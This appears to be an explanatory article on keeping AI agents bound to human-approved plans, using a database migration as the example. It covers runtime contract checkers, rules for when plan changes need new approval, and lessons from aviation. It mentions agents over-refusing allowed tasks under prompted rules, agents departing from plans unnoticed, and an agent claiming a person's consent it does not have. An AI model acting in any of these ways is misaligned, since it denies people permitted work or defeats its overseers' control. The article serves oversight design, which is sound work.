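With the rules in its prompt, the agent remained fairly safe but increasingly refused tasks that the rules allowed. The guard model was even more cautious. With contracts, safety and the completion of allowed tasks both stayed high. But for tasks with only one or two constraints, prompting was just as safe and let the agent do more work, so a short list of rules may not need a separate checker.

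Safety also depended less on the agent's ability under contracts than under prompting. With a weaker model, average safety fell from 94% to 45% under prompting but stayed at 98% under contracts. Average success under contracts still fell, from 90% to 68%, because blocking a wrong action doesn't help the agent find the right one.

These results probably overstate what a company could expect. Xiao and colleagues built the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark uses to judge the agent. When they applied the contracts to recorded runs from the 23 models, the checker caught only about 75% of the unsafe ones. They attribute nearly all the misses to rules that the contracts didn't cover. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software.

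### Binding the executor to the approved plan

A company can combine these methods so that the agent can't depart from an approved plan unnoticed. For the database move, it would work like this:

1. When the reviewer approves the plan, a program stores that exact version, along with every script the plan uses. The agent can read this copy but not change it.
2. Someone translates each step into the commands it allows, with their targets. Step 5, for example, allows one change to the name orders-db, and only to B's address.
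3. A program outside the agent keeps track of the current step and grants the access that step needs. During step 4, the agent can read the database on A but not write to it.
4. Before each command runs, the program compares it with the current step, takes fresh readings for the preconditions and checks the log for any earlier action that must have happened.
5. If the command doesn't fit, the program blocks it and tells the agent why. ContrAgent can also suggest a safe alternative or refer the decision to a person.
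6. After each command, the program compares the result with what the plan expects. An unexpected result sends the agent to the planned branch or stops the work.
7. At a hold point, the program waits for consent from the named person's own account. A message from the agent claiming that the person has agreed doesn't count.
8. At the end, the program looks for anything still outstanding, such as the nightly backup on B.

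The last check is necessary because a program can't enforce every rule by blocking commands. It can stop an agent from reopening the shop too early, but no single command breaks the rule that the agent must eventually set up a backup. That failure is certain only once the work ends without a backup.

Soteria, the system whose plan language appeared earlier, normally binds the agent less tightly. In Soteria, He and colleagues give the agent its plan as a flowchart that shrinks to the remaining steps as results arrive. The agent may choose other actions unless they break a rule. For high-stakes work, Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the plan's own next steps. A reviewer who has approved a particular sequence needs the strict mode, since the agent could otherwise take an action that breaks no written rule but that the reviewer never saw.

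The program can control only what passes through it, so the agent must have no other route to the servers. If step 4 runs a script, the script's contents must also stay unchanged after approval.

### Which changes need a new approval

Even a good plan may need changes during the work. The stop-and-resubmit branch described earlier covers surprises that the plan can't handle. The company also needs a rule for smaller changes that the agent proposes. A reasonable test is whether the change could alter the reviewer's answer to any of the six questions about a step.

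| Change | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the tables in a different order | Continue and record it | The plan left the order open. |
| Make the second copy attempt that the plan allows | Continue and record it | The reviewer has approved the retry. |
| Use a different server, volume or database | Ask for approval | Nobody has checked the new target. |
| Edit a script | Ask for approval | The step reads the same, but its effects may differ. |
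| Accept five missing orders instead of none | Ask for approval | Later steps depend on this check. |
| Move a step from after a hold point to before it | Ask for approval | The step would happen before the inspection. |
| Obtain wider access to A | Ask for approval | Mistakes that were impossible become possible. |

The agent shouldn't decide for itself which changes are minor. A program can compare the new plan with the approved one and flag any difference in targets, scripts, checks, order or access. It should always compare against the approved version rather than the previous one, because a series of small changes could add up to a different plan.

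The reviewer then needs to see the differences and every later step that relies on them. If nobody is available at 2:30 a.m., the agent returns the shop to A and waits.

Frequent replanning makes this harder. In customer-service tasks, Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer sends a message. A person couldn't approve every plan, so these tasks have to rely on standing rules, with a person approving only irreversible actions.

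### The case against strict adherence

Aviation specialists regard a written procedure as only one part of safe work. Degani and Wiener describe four levels: philosophy, policies, procedures and practice. Philosophy is management's broad view of how the airline should operate. Policies turn this view into general requirements, procedures specify how to do particular tasks, and practice is what crews actually do. Barshi and colleagues use the same account.

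When procedures don't fit the conditions of a flight, crews tend to develop their own practices. Degani and Wiener want airlines to narrow the gap between procedures and practice, which may require changing the procedures. They also allow technique, a pilot's personal way of doing a task within the limits of the procedure.

For the database move, the company's philosophy might be that losing a night's work is better than losing an order. One of its policies might be that nobody deletes data without a tested backup. The plan is the procedure, and the server logs record the practice. An agent that knows the philosophy and policies can reason from them when the plan doesn't fit. If many agents depart from the same step, the company should examine the step before tightening enforcement.

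Dekker (2003), in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail*, contrasts two views of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the safest way to do a task, and safety comes from following it. In the second, procedures are resources for action that can't anticipate every situation, so safety depends on people's skill in judging when and how to adapt them. Suchman (1987) had argued similarly in *Plans and Situated Actions* that a plan can guide what people do but can't determine it.

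Dekker points out that people can fail by keeping to a procedure that doesn't fit the situation, or by adapting it without knowing enough about the consequences. Pressure to comply makes the first failure more likely, and telling people to use their judgement makes the second more likely.

#### US Airways flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 flew into a flock of geese at less than 3,000 feet, shortly after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and lost nearly all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later, the crew landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

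The first officer turned to the checklist for a failure of both engines. Airbus had designed it for failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew would have much longer to try restarting the engines. According to the NTSB's report, the crew completed only about a third of it and never reached the items on preparing to land on water. The captain had started the auxiliary power unit almost immediately, before the checklist called for it. The NTSB considered this critical because it kept electrical power available.

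A program that enforced the checklist strictly would have blocked the captain from starting the unit early. It might also have kept the crew working on the engines until the aircraft hit the water.

### When an agent should depart from its plan

Flight 1549 is also evidence for writing procedures carefully. The checklist's fault was an unstated precondition that the aircraft be high enough to leave time for the steps. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers and airlines develop checklists for losing both engines at low altitude. The crew still used the most suitable checklist they had, and they took one important action early.

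A more important difference is that an aircraft without engines can't stop and wait for advice. The database agent can return to A at any time until the shop reopens, losing one night's work. When an agent can stop safely, it can propose a change and let someone else decide. An agent that controls a hospital's power supply may not be able to stop safely, so its plan should authorise certain emergency actions in advance.

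Existing rules make such exceptions. US aviation regulations let a captain depart from the rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. US nuclear regulations let a plant depart from its licence conditions in an emergency when nothing else will adequately protect the public, but a licensed senior operator must approve the action first. The nuclear rule is the better model for an AI agent, because it allows a quick departure without leaving the decision to whoever proposed it.

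Dekker's argument also assumes that the person adapting the procedure has the skill to do so, and AI models may not. Yuan and colleagues reviewed 557 failed runs from four models. In 39.1% of them, the model gave a reason for an action that conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. One model left the standby battery off after an electrical fire, reasoning that this was part of the fire procedure, although the task required it to restore power. Several models gave the same reasons, which sounded sensible but were wrong for that aircraft.

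Better models did not fully overcome this. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs on the tasks where such reasons were common, compared with 80% on control tasks that the weakest models had found about equally hard. A second model reviewing a departure might well accept the same plausible mistake. These models showed poor judgement without a handbook to consult, and they might do better with one.

### A plan too rigid to work or too loose to review

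A company can compare rigid and loose plans by estimating what their failures cost. Suppose each abandoned night wastes $1,000 of preparation, and an unreviewed harmful change costs $50,000. A rigid plan stops at every surprise, so 30% of attempts fail. A loose plan lets the agent improvise, so it always finishes, but the agent makes a harmful change in 2% of moves. A third plan has approved tolerances, such as a permitted retry or a range of finishing times. It stops on 10% of nights, and its tolerances allow a harmful change in 0.2% of moves.

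If a share *q* of attempts fail, the company will abandon *q* / (1 − *q*) nights on average before it succeeds. For the rigid plan, this is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43 nights.

| Plan | Wasted preparation | Expected loss from harmful changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | $429 | $0 | $429 |
| With tolerances | $111 | $100 | $211 |
| Loose | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

These figures are invented, but the rigid plan remains cheaper than the loose one as long as the chance of a harmful change is above about 0.9%. However, the rigid plan's costs are easier to see, because everyone notices when a night's work is abandoned, while a loose plan may work 50 times before it loses any orders. Managers who look only at recent results will therefore be tempted to relax the controls.

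Tolerances take more thought to write than single fixed values, and the reviewer has to check both ends of each range. This extra effort isn't always worthwhile. If the worst outcome cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, the loose plan would cost $100 on average and the plan with tolerances would cost $121, before counting the reviewer's time.
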